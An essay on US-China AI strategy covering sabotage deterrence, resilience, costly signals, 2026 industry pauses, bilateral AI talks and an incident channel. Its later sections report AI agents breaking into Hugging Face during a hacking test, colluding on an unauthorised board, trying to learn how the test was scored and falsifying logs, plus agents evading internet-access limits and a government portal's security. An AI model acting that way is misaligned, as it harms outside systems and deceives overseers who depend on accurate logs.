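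The United States might also try to make sabotage unnecessary by promising not to use superintelligence against China. Such a promise would face the commitment problem, but Delaney suggests that American developers could strengthen it by training their AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept this constraint. China would also need a way to check that the rule was in place and that nobody could remove it.

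Delaney adds that a country with a decisive advantage could defeat any rival, but might still suffer heavy losses in doing so. If China could still destroy a few American cities, or if the United States would lose valuable trade by attacking, Washington might have little to gain from overthrowing the Chinese government. This might reassure Beijing slightly, but Chinese leaders might not want their survival to depend on an American calculation.

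### Whether the United States would back down

Sabotage might only slow the United States down. Abecassis points out that developers monitor their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Computing equipment is more varied than those centrifuges and has many operators, so a single attack would be unlikely to disable most of it.

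Abecassis has also seen this in tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both programmes continued more slowly. He had not come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. As he says, this is a small sample, and players don't face real casualties or voters.

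Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its plan will fail, whereas deterrence by punishment persuades it that retaliation would outweigh the gains. MAIM is mainly a form of denial, which strategists usually consider less likely to escalate. But if sabotage only slows a project, a government that believes it is competing for world dominance may accept the delay. The saboteur would then have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and MAIM would become much more dangerous.

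Rehman and colleagues also point out that a government has little reason to give up its AI programme voluntarily if the only penalty for continuing is that a rival destroys the programme. The country loses the programme either way, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. The threat might even encourage the country to hurry, because it could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first.

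Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined country. If rivals threatened sabotage only against the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, a developer might choose slower methods that kept people in charge. A country that wanted to continue anyway would have to spend money and time on protection, leaving less for research. If it also refused to talk or allow transparency, its rivals would learn something about its intentions.

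This partly answers Rehman and colleagues, because a developer with a safer method available could avoid the attack without losing everything. It is more convincing than the claim that MAIM would stop a state willing to accept any loss. But the rival would have to see which method a laboratory is using, which may be even harder than seeing how large its data centres are. Heavy protection is also ambiguous evidence, since a country might fortify its laboratories to stop thieves or because it feared an unjustified attack.

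Delaney thinks the United States would probably compromise if China could do serious damage. Most Americans don't regard world dominance as a priority, and an agreement that left both countries secure would satisfy most American aims. Compute is still concentrated enough to be vulnerable, so protecting it would take time and money. China might also corrupt an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and make the armed forces afraid to rely on it. A Chinese government worried enough to use sabotage might be willing to limit its own AI development.

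American leaders could still refuse to slow down because giving in would look weak. Delaney suggests that a president might avoid looking weak by presenting a slowdown as a response to American safety concerns rather than to Chinese threats. That would be easier after covert sabotage, which both governments could keep quiet about, than after a missile strike that the public knew about.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters depends heavily on how many sites a saboteur would have to reach. Attacks on a few well-chosen sites might delay one company's leading project, but other companies could continue. This problem would be worse for an American saboteur because China has many capable developers. The two countries might therefore not be equally vulnerable, although MAIM is supposed to be mutual.

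### Whether governments should want MAIM

Delaney compares three possible outcomes. In one, the threat of sabotage escalates into nuclear war. In another, it leads to a long joint slowdown, which gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, and the United States and China share the future. In the third, China never resorts to sabotage, the United States races ahead with less time for safety, and the future may be under American control.

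People can rank these differently without disagreeing about any fact. Someone who thinks researchers are very unlikely to make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one. Someone who thinks the problem is fairly easy, or who particularly fears sharing power with the Chinese Communist Party, may prefer an American lead. Wildeford and Delaney warn that MAIM could entrench the present balance of power, and that a chance to make the world more democratic would be lost.

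These views lead to opposite advice about security. Supporters of MAIM have a reason to leave laboratories somewhat vulnerable. One option Delaney lists for them is not to pursue level 5, the highest level of security. Rivals could then see what was happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Supporters of an American lead would instead strengthen data centres, spread out training and promise severe retaliation.

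A laboratory that remains open to sabotage by Beijing can't easily stop Beijing from stealing its model weights, and it may also be exposed to other governments and criminals. The risk of theft is a serious drawback of MAIM, because theft could shorten the lead that some developers hope to use for safety work, and a stolen model may spread beyond the first thief.

Delaney argues that some measures would be useful on either view. Research on verification would make a later agreement possible, research on AI safety could shorten any pause that proved necessary, and closer monitoring of American laboratories would help the US government notice dangerous work there.

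### Resilience instead of threats

RAND researchers have proposed making both countries harder to harm, instead of keeping AI projects vulnerable. In February 2026 Mazarr described one version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would collect better intelligence about AI progress in China and elsewhere, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare society to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents.

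Mazarr's strategy centres on preparing society. This includes protecting AI laboratories and data centres, making cybersecurity for essential services much stronger, planning for recovery from disasters, and working to keep AI under control. He expects the main danger to be a series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to develop a pathogen or an AI system causing harm on its own. Attacks on Chinese data centres would do little to prevent most of these, because few would come from the Chinese government.

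In April 2026 Frelinger and Mueller proposed the AGI Rideout Strategy, inspired by the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack doesn't have to launch its weapons at the first warning, because enough of them will survive to respond later. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be resilient enough to keep advancing through a conflict, and the armed forces to be able to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever country gets ahead and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

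Resilience would make attacks less attractive without requiring the United States to prove that it could stop a Chinese project. In the preventive-war example, an attack with a cost of 0.2 was never worthwhile if it had only a 25% chance of working. Protecting data centres could therefore discourage a Chinese strike even if Beijing remained just as afraid of losing the race. If China also became more resilient, it would have less to lose by coming second and less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

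China might see protected American data centres as preparation for a sprint. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily fortified race would cause panic. Mazarr hopes to prevent this with promises and greater openness, but he also wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure. If China did the same, each side would find it harder to learn about the other, yet his plan depends partly on better intelligence. Visible, clearly defensive protections, such as backup power or better cybersecurity for hospitals, would avoid most of this problem.

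Resilience also takes time to build. An essay listed in RAND's *Research and Commentary* argues that nuclear strategists had time to adapt but AGI won't allow that time, so governments may have to create the necessary safeguards in advance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as sources of competitive strength, an argument that may appeal more to governments determined to win.

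Mazarr's plan relies heavily on his expectation that progress will be gradual. If AI did produce a sudden and overwhelming advantage, stronger power grids and dispersed data centres might not protect the country that was behind. The Rideout strategy relies less on any one forecast, but it doesn't limit the pace of development, so it offers little protection against an AI system that its own developers can't control. MAIM would at least give a foreign government a reason to intervene before developers lost control, though this would help only if the government noticed in time and its intervention didn't start a war.

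## What tone and restraint can change

Stronger defences and threats of sabotage both change what a rival could gain by attacking. A government can also try to make its rival less afraid by changing how it talks about AI and by holding back from some uses of it. But this gentler approach calms some rivals and emboldens others.

### Which rival one faces

The security dilemma can trap two states even if neither wants anything from the other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when preparations for the two look alike. AI meets the second condition, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from a satellite whatever runs inside it. It is less certain that AI will make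 attacking easier, though Rendall and colleagues report fears that it could, for instance by helping states or terrorists invent biological weapons.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis had already described two models of how rivalries go wrong. In the spiral model, both states only want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Threats frighten a rival that had no plans to attack, so it arms. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, and concessions persuade it that it can demand more. People who fear a spiral often cite the arms build-up before the First World War, while people who fear looking weak cite the concessions to Hitler in the 1930s.

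| | If the rival only seeks safety | If the rival seeks to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and a build-up | It arms out of fear, and both are less safe | It holds back |
| Concessions and restraint | It relaxes and may respond in kind | It takes the gain and asks for more |

People who disagree about tone therefore often disagree about what the rival wants. Americans who think China mainly wants growth and security will want less talk of winning, while those who think China would use any lead against the United States will want more pressure. Beijing has to judge American intentions too, and the US government's AI plan opens with a call for "global dominance".

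A state's motives can also differ from one issue to another. On AI, China might want only to keep itself safe, yet still be willing to use force over Taiwan. American restraint would then make sense on AI but could be dangerous in the Taiwan Strait.

### Words and acts

Tone is what leaders and companies say, such as a speech about winning the race. Reassurance is an act meant to show peaceful intent, such as inviting a rival's experts to watch a safety test. Restraint means giving up an advantage, for whatever reason. A company that holds back a model because it misbehaved in testing shows restraint but isn't trying to reassure anyone abroad.

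Words alone reveal little about a state's intentions, because an aggressive state also has reason to sound peaceful. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argued that states can build trust through costly signals, meaning acts that show peaceful intent because an aggressive state would have to give up too much to imitate them. One of his cases is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev made large cuts to Soviet forces that a government planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep.

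Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be expansionist or to seek only safety. (The numbers here are invented, and the two governments could be swapped.) If Beijing makes a friendly speech that either type of government would make, Washington's estimate that it seeks only safety stays at 50%. But suppose Beijing does something that 80% of safety-seeking governments would do and only 20% of expansionist ones. Among 100 governments, half of each type, 40 safety-seekers and 10 expansionists would do it. Since 40 of those 50 seek only safety, Washington's estimate rises to 80%.

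| What the rival might do | Safety-seekers who do it | Expansionists who do it | Chance it only seeks safety, if it acts | Same, if it doesn't act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly speech | 100% | 100% | 50% | (Both always act) |
| A cheap gesture | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| A costly act | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| A very costly act | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

The last row shows a problem that Kydd also discusses. An act that involves a large sacrifice is the most convincing, but most safety-seeking governments won't risk it because they don't trust their rival either. The sacrifice has to be large enough to discourage an aggressor from sending the same signal, but small enough that a frightened, peaceful state can still make it.

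The starting belief matters too. An official who saw only a 10% chance that Beijing was peaceful would raise that to about 31% after the costly act, and would probably still want to race. In the earlier stag hunt, a government that put its loss from a catastrophe at 20 should have restrained itself only if its rival's chance of racing was below 12.5%. If expansionists race and safety-seekers don't, an official who started at even odds would still put that chance at 20% after the costly act, which is too high. A second, independent act would lower it to about 6%.

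Restraint is also weak evidence of a state's intentions when the state has no choice. China is short of chips and capital, so it would spend far less on AI than the United States even if it were expansionist.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share what they learn about making AI safe. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, and sharing would also signal a wish to avoid a race. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The practical case for sharing is strong, but its value as a signal is less clear. If even an expansionist state gains when its rival's AI is safer, it would share the research too, so sharing would be weak evidence of peaceful intentions. It would be stronger evidence if the research also made AI systems more useful,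 because the state would then be helping its rival compete.

### Osgood's small steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for a state to build trust with a rival without taking a large risk at the start. The state announces a small concession, then carries it out on schedule. It invites its rival to respond but doesn't bargain over the response. If the rival does something similar, the next step can be larger. Throughout, the state keeps enough military strength to protect itself if the rival takes advantage.

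President Kennedy tried something close to this the following year. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. Within ten days the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

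The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated these months as a test of the theory, and the sequence fits Osgood's scheme well. But the two countries had come close to nuclear war over Cuba only eight months earlier, so both leaders already had a strong reason to reduce the danger. Kennedy's step also gave up little, since the United States had just finished a large series of tests and could continue underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries kept testing underground and building missiles.

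### What talk of a race can do

Most American politicians who talk about winning the AI race are speaking to Americans, but officials in Beijing hear them too. In their 2018 paper, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh say the race narrative could be dangerous even without an actual race. The dangers they consider include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. They also look for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

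The narrative could do harm by making people give up on cooperation too early. A post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that many people building AI very fast doesn't prove that going fast is in their interest. If everyone assumes it is, they will also assume their rivals can't be persuaded to slow down, and nobody will try. Babic and Wong (2026), who compare AI competition to a stag hunt, worry more that when communication breaks down, one side may overestimate the threat from the other and start an escalation neither wanted.

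The clearest effects so far are on American rules. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. In 2026 President Trump cancelled an executive order on AI hours before the signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Two weeks later he released a slimmer version that cut a ninety-day period to thirty days, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for the past four years, according to the same article. The best Chinese models stayed within months of the American ones during that time, so domestic rules evidently don't remove a country from the competition, though China might have done better without them.

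Chinese officials use less of this language. *AI's Great Power Paradox*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, finds fewer exhortations about a race in China's public statements and more about international cooperation, which it attributes to both conviction and diplomatic strategy. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that a relationship defined mainly as a race will deepen mistrust. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, from the same centre, Xiao regrets that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates US policy discussions.

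These statements may well be sincere, but a country that is behind would also want the leader to relax, so they are like the friendly speech in the first row of the table. American race talk is somewhat more informative to Beijing, because a government that wanted to calm its rival would probably avoid it. But much of it comes from politicians seeking votes and companies seeking lighter rules, so Chinese analysts who read every speech as a statement of strategy would overestimate the threat.

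### Whether race talk changes public opinion

Researchers have tested some of these messages on the American public. In a survey experiment published in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, they told every respondent that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was starting. Some respondents then went straight to the questions, while others first read one of three short news articles. In one, a national security official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

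Respondents then weakly agreed, on average, with two statements, one favouring more investment in military AI and the other favouring working hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated. The articles had little effect on these answers, except that Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Hawking's version had no comparable effect, so the drop may be due as much to the speaker or the wording as to the warning about war.

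The experiment can't show what effect the idea of a race has by itself, because even participants who weren't given an article had just read about an arms race. A better test would describe the same technology to one group as a race and to another as a shared problem. It would also have to include officials, since they decide on chip controls and safety rules.

Opinion polls suggest that Americans want both safety rules and a national lead in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not important at all. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and more Republicans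 supported regulation than opposed it. In the firm's poll a year earlier, a majority had also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

America's New Majority Project, which polls Americans to test political messages, concludes that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI can "soften support" for restrictions on the technology. Even so, only a minority of respondents favoured rapid development. The argument that regulation would help China therefore seems to persuade politicians more than voters.

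*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found the weakest support for international rules in China and the US, the two that matter most here. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation. People who thought AI more risky also put more weight on safety relative to innovation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that evidence of danger may build more support for safety rules than arguments about whether the competition is a race.

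### Calls to slow down, and pauses, in 2026

The most prominent calls for restraint in 2026 came from inside American AI companies. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. That month Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of development, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Other company heads have been less interested in restraint. In August Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a piece quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

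Some companies did pause some of their work. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

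Neither government followed. President Trump answered the September calls by insisting that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. At the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Beijing has also rejected proposals for a slowdown. That refusal is weak evidence of which kind of rival China is, since even a China that only wanted safety might refuse an agreement that left it several months behind.

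The pauses were real restraint. They delayed the companies' work, probably lost them money, and may have prevented further accidents. But they were poor signals to Beijing, because the companies were responding to faults in their own systems and would have had much the same reason to pause whether or not Washington wanted to dominate China. A Chinese official might conclude from the pauses that American laboratories were worried about losing control, but would learn very little about how the United States would use a superintelligence. The president's statements suggested that it would use one to dominate China.

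No Chinese laboratory appears to have announced a pause in return, though one could have slowed down without saying so. On 21 August, three days after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model, according to Bloomberg. DeepSeek must have done most of the training earlier, so the release doesn't show that it took advantage of the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic also hadn't made their pauses a step in Osgood's sense, which would have required announcing them in advance and inviting Chinese laboratories to do the same. The events of 2026 therefore can't show whether Chinese laboratories would match such a pause.

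### Warm meetings and tighter chip limits

Relations between the two presidents grew warmer in the same months. When Trump arrived in Shenzhen on 18 November for their third meeting of the year, Xi Jinping met him at the airport and hugged him. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), Xi had not welcomed any other foreign leader at an airport since he took power in 2012. The gesture returned the reception Trump had given him in Washington in September. Trump called Xi his friend and said the countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge.

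Days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Treasury and State Departments helped draft the measures, and that the heads of both sat beside Trump at the meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, called the meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's fundamental choice to compete with China.

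Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Xi's warmth had a practical reason. Chinese officials had noticed that the chip limits came from one side of a divided administration, so good relations with the president might prevent more of them. If so, the welcome was a way to gain influence, and Xi would have had the same reason to give it whatever he planned to do with AI. It was at best equivalent to the easy gesture in the table, which moved the chance from 50% to 54%.

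Small gestures can still be useful. Leaders who are on good terms may call each other before assuming that an accident was an attack. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that governments may want to begin with a relatively easy issue, such as farm trade, because early results can build mutual trust. But this trust would be between two men, one of whom has two years left in office. The new Congress, in which Democrats want stricter chip controls, would take office in January.

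Washington could learn more from how China handles minerals. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire later in November. Garcia Herrero also advised Beijing not to bring back its controls on rare earths, a group of metals important to electronics and weapons, because doing so would wreck the trade truce. If China kept exporting, it would give up a real means of pressure, but its motive would still be unclear because it also benefits from the truce.

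### Whether restraint gives away the lead

The main objection to restraint is that a side that slows down alone will fall behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the claim that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so much in it. If so, slowing down means giving up power, and an expansionist rival would use the time to catch up. The deterrence model predicts the same.

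The longer a pause lasts, the more of its lead the United States would lose. If every American laboratory stopped for two weeks while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose between 6% and 12% of a lead of four to eight months. It might lose less, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would soon have less to learn from. It would lose less still if only one company paused, since another American laboratory could take that company's place at the front. The objection is much stronger against the six-month pause Aschenbrenner had in mind.

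Small pauses therefore overcome the objection about the lead, but they don't reassure anyone much, because an expansionist state could also make them without losing much. Osgood's solution was to take a series of small steps and stop if the rival didn't respond. That limits the loss but takes time. If each side needed three months to notice a step and respond to it, four exchanges would take two years. A government that expected superintelligence within a year or two might not start.

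The kind of restraint may matter more than the amount. A general pause delays a peaceful government and an aggressive one about equally, so it hardly helps a rival tell them apart. A government would reveal more about its intentions by giving up something an aggressor would particularly want. For example, it could forbid its laboratories to let AI systems design their successors without human involvement. A government that wanted safe and profitable AI could accept this fairly easily, because its companies could go on improving and selling their products, but one that hoped to gain a sudden, overwhelming lead would lose its best chance of doing so. The promise would be worth little, however, unless the rival could check that the laboratories were obeying it.

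## Agreements between Washington and Beijing, and whether they can be checked

Agreements between rivals differ in how much they require of each side. A communication measure, such as a hotline, commits two governments only to pass on information. A declared norm is a public promise, such as to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, with no agreed way to check that it is kept. A verified limit caps something, such as the size of a training run, and lets each side check that the other complies. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on several communication measures and one clear norm about AI, but no verified limits.

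Two governments don't need inspectors for an agreement if both already want to do what they promise, because neither gains by cheating. Limits on AI development are harder to maintain without inspectors, because two states in a prisoner's dilemma would each gain by cheating.

### From Geneva to Washington

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco, and their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Officials discussed AI's risks and global governance in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (央视新闻, 2026), a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently.

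The Lima statement declares a norm, but neither country has let the other inspect its nuclear command system, and neither is likely to. The promise to keep launch decisions in human hands is probably easy to keep, because a leader who gave them to a machine would lose power and run a terrible risk. A government would be tempted to do so if it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, the fear behind the Soviet "dead hand".

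When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

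China's Commerce Ministry called the September talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva, but outside that mechanism. Trade negotiators are in charge of the new talks. They meet often and have their presidents' attention, which helps keep AI on the agenda. But they don't run laboratories or armed forces, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI too.

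After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

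The two governments see the dialogue somewhat differently. The White House said Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence", but two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still used the term AI. He also said, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing it. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, so the two governments may find it easier to agree to talk privately than to agree on what the talks should lead to.

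| Date | What the governments agreed | Type of agreement | Whether each side can tell if the other complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declared norm | No |
| May 2026 | To hold talks on AI | Communication measure | Yes, because the other side either attends or doesn't |
| September 2026 | To continue the dialogue and set up an incident channel | Communication measure | Only partly, because silence may mean that nothing has happened |
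| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI (on Bessent's account) | Declared norm, with no written text | No |

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His words, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain two different rules: a human must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and neither side may launch a "major military operation" without a human. The second rule would let an AI system choose and attack individual targets once a human had launched the operation.

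In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, 2026). This covers all uses of AI but sets no specific rule for any of them, and the account doesn't mention military decisions. The Chinese foreign ministry's account also included no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz.

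These accounts are compatible. Xi's words could cover weapons, and Bessent may have been reporting something the presidents said in private. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In a dispute, Beijing could deny promising anything about military decisions without contradicting its published account. The Lima statement is narrower but much firmer, because Chinese state media still repeat it.

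Even a written rule would have to define human involvement. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could simply approve the whole operation. Human involvement alone may guarantee little, as a recent mistake shows. According to the CCTV programme, CNN reported in September that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying nuclear material. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. An officer checked again and found the error just in time.

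The officer's check is the best argument for keeping humans involved, but the analyst was also human and had trusted the machine. If the officer had trusted it too, American forces would have boarded the ship without breaking either of Bessent's rules.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, expects this kind of trust to grow in wartime. He told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever AI recommends. He also said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Officials from the two countries could write some together without revealing anything about their weapons.

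Inspectors could do little to check compliance with such a rule. A drone that waits for a human to press a button looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the wait within minutes.

### What became of the November talks

Before the Shenzhen meeting, American officials gave different impressions of how far the talks had got. On 10 November Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

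In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also rejected global regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He didn't say what these would cover or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

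Officials had therefore been in contact, and the presidents had talked about AI, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue in November. Whether the promised exchange took place depends on whether the presidents' conversation counts. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

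The state of the incident channel is also unclear. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in the autumn that he understood it was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents' next chance to settle this is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they must also address tariffs and the trade truce.

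### What an incident channel needs

The events of July 2026 show what such a channel would have to handle. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. They also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

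Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead, Beijing would have seen, for a week, a large, coordinated attack from an American company's systems, with signs of an attempt to hide the evidence. If Chinese officials had called Washington, nobody there could have explained the attack, because the company responsible didn't yet know about its role.

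An incident channel therefore depends first on reporting within each country. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California has had such a rule since January 2026, but developers generally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, and the report goes to a state emergency office. Under that deadline, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report the attack on Hugging Face, three weeks after it ended. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, though that rule isn't specific to AI.

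Companies may also be slow to admit what they know. In June an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got past the security of an Australian government health portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI publicly apologised on 28 September, according to the CCTV programme.

The two governments would also have to agree on a threshold for an alert. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Hugging Face agents had broken into a similar Chinese website, an alert would have been required under Triolo's threshold but perhaps not under Chan's.

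A low threshold would catch more accidents early, but the people on duty might start ignoring alerts if too many were minor. If the threshold were high, each message would remain important, but the company might not know how much damage its agents had done until it was too late for a warning to help. The two countries could reduce this problem by sending routine notices to technical staff and saving urgent calls for serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

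Someone also has to answer, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. In the United States, that could be CAISI. Because CAISI also publishes unfavourable comparisons of Chinese models, Beijing might want it to keep the two jobs well apart.

The hardest requirement is that the other side believes the alert. A government whose own hackers had been caught could blame a runaway AI agent, and that excuse becomes more plausible the more often real agents escape. An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, since an attacker would rarely reveal its own operation, and more convincing still if it tells the victim how to block the agents.

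Such an alert could also reveal what a company's newest model can do, or which of its defences failed. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The two governments could limit this problem by agreeing on a short standard message that gives the time of the incident, the systems at risk and the steps to stop it, but not how the model works.

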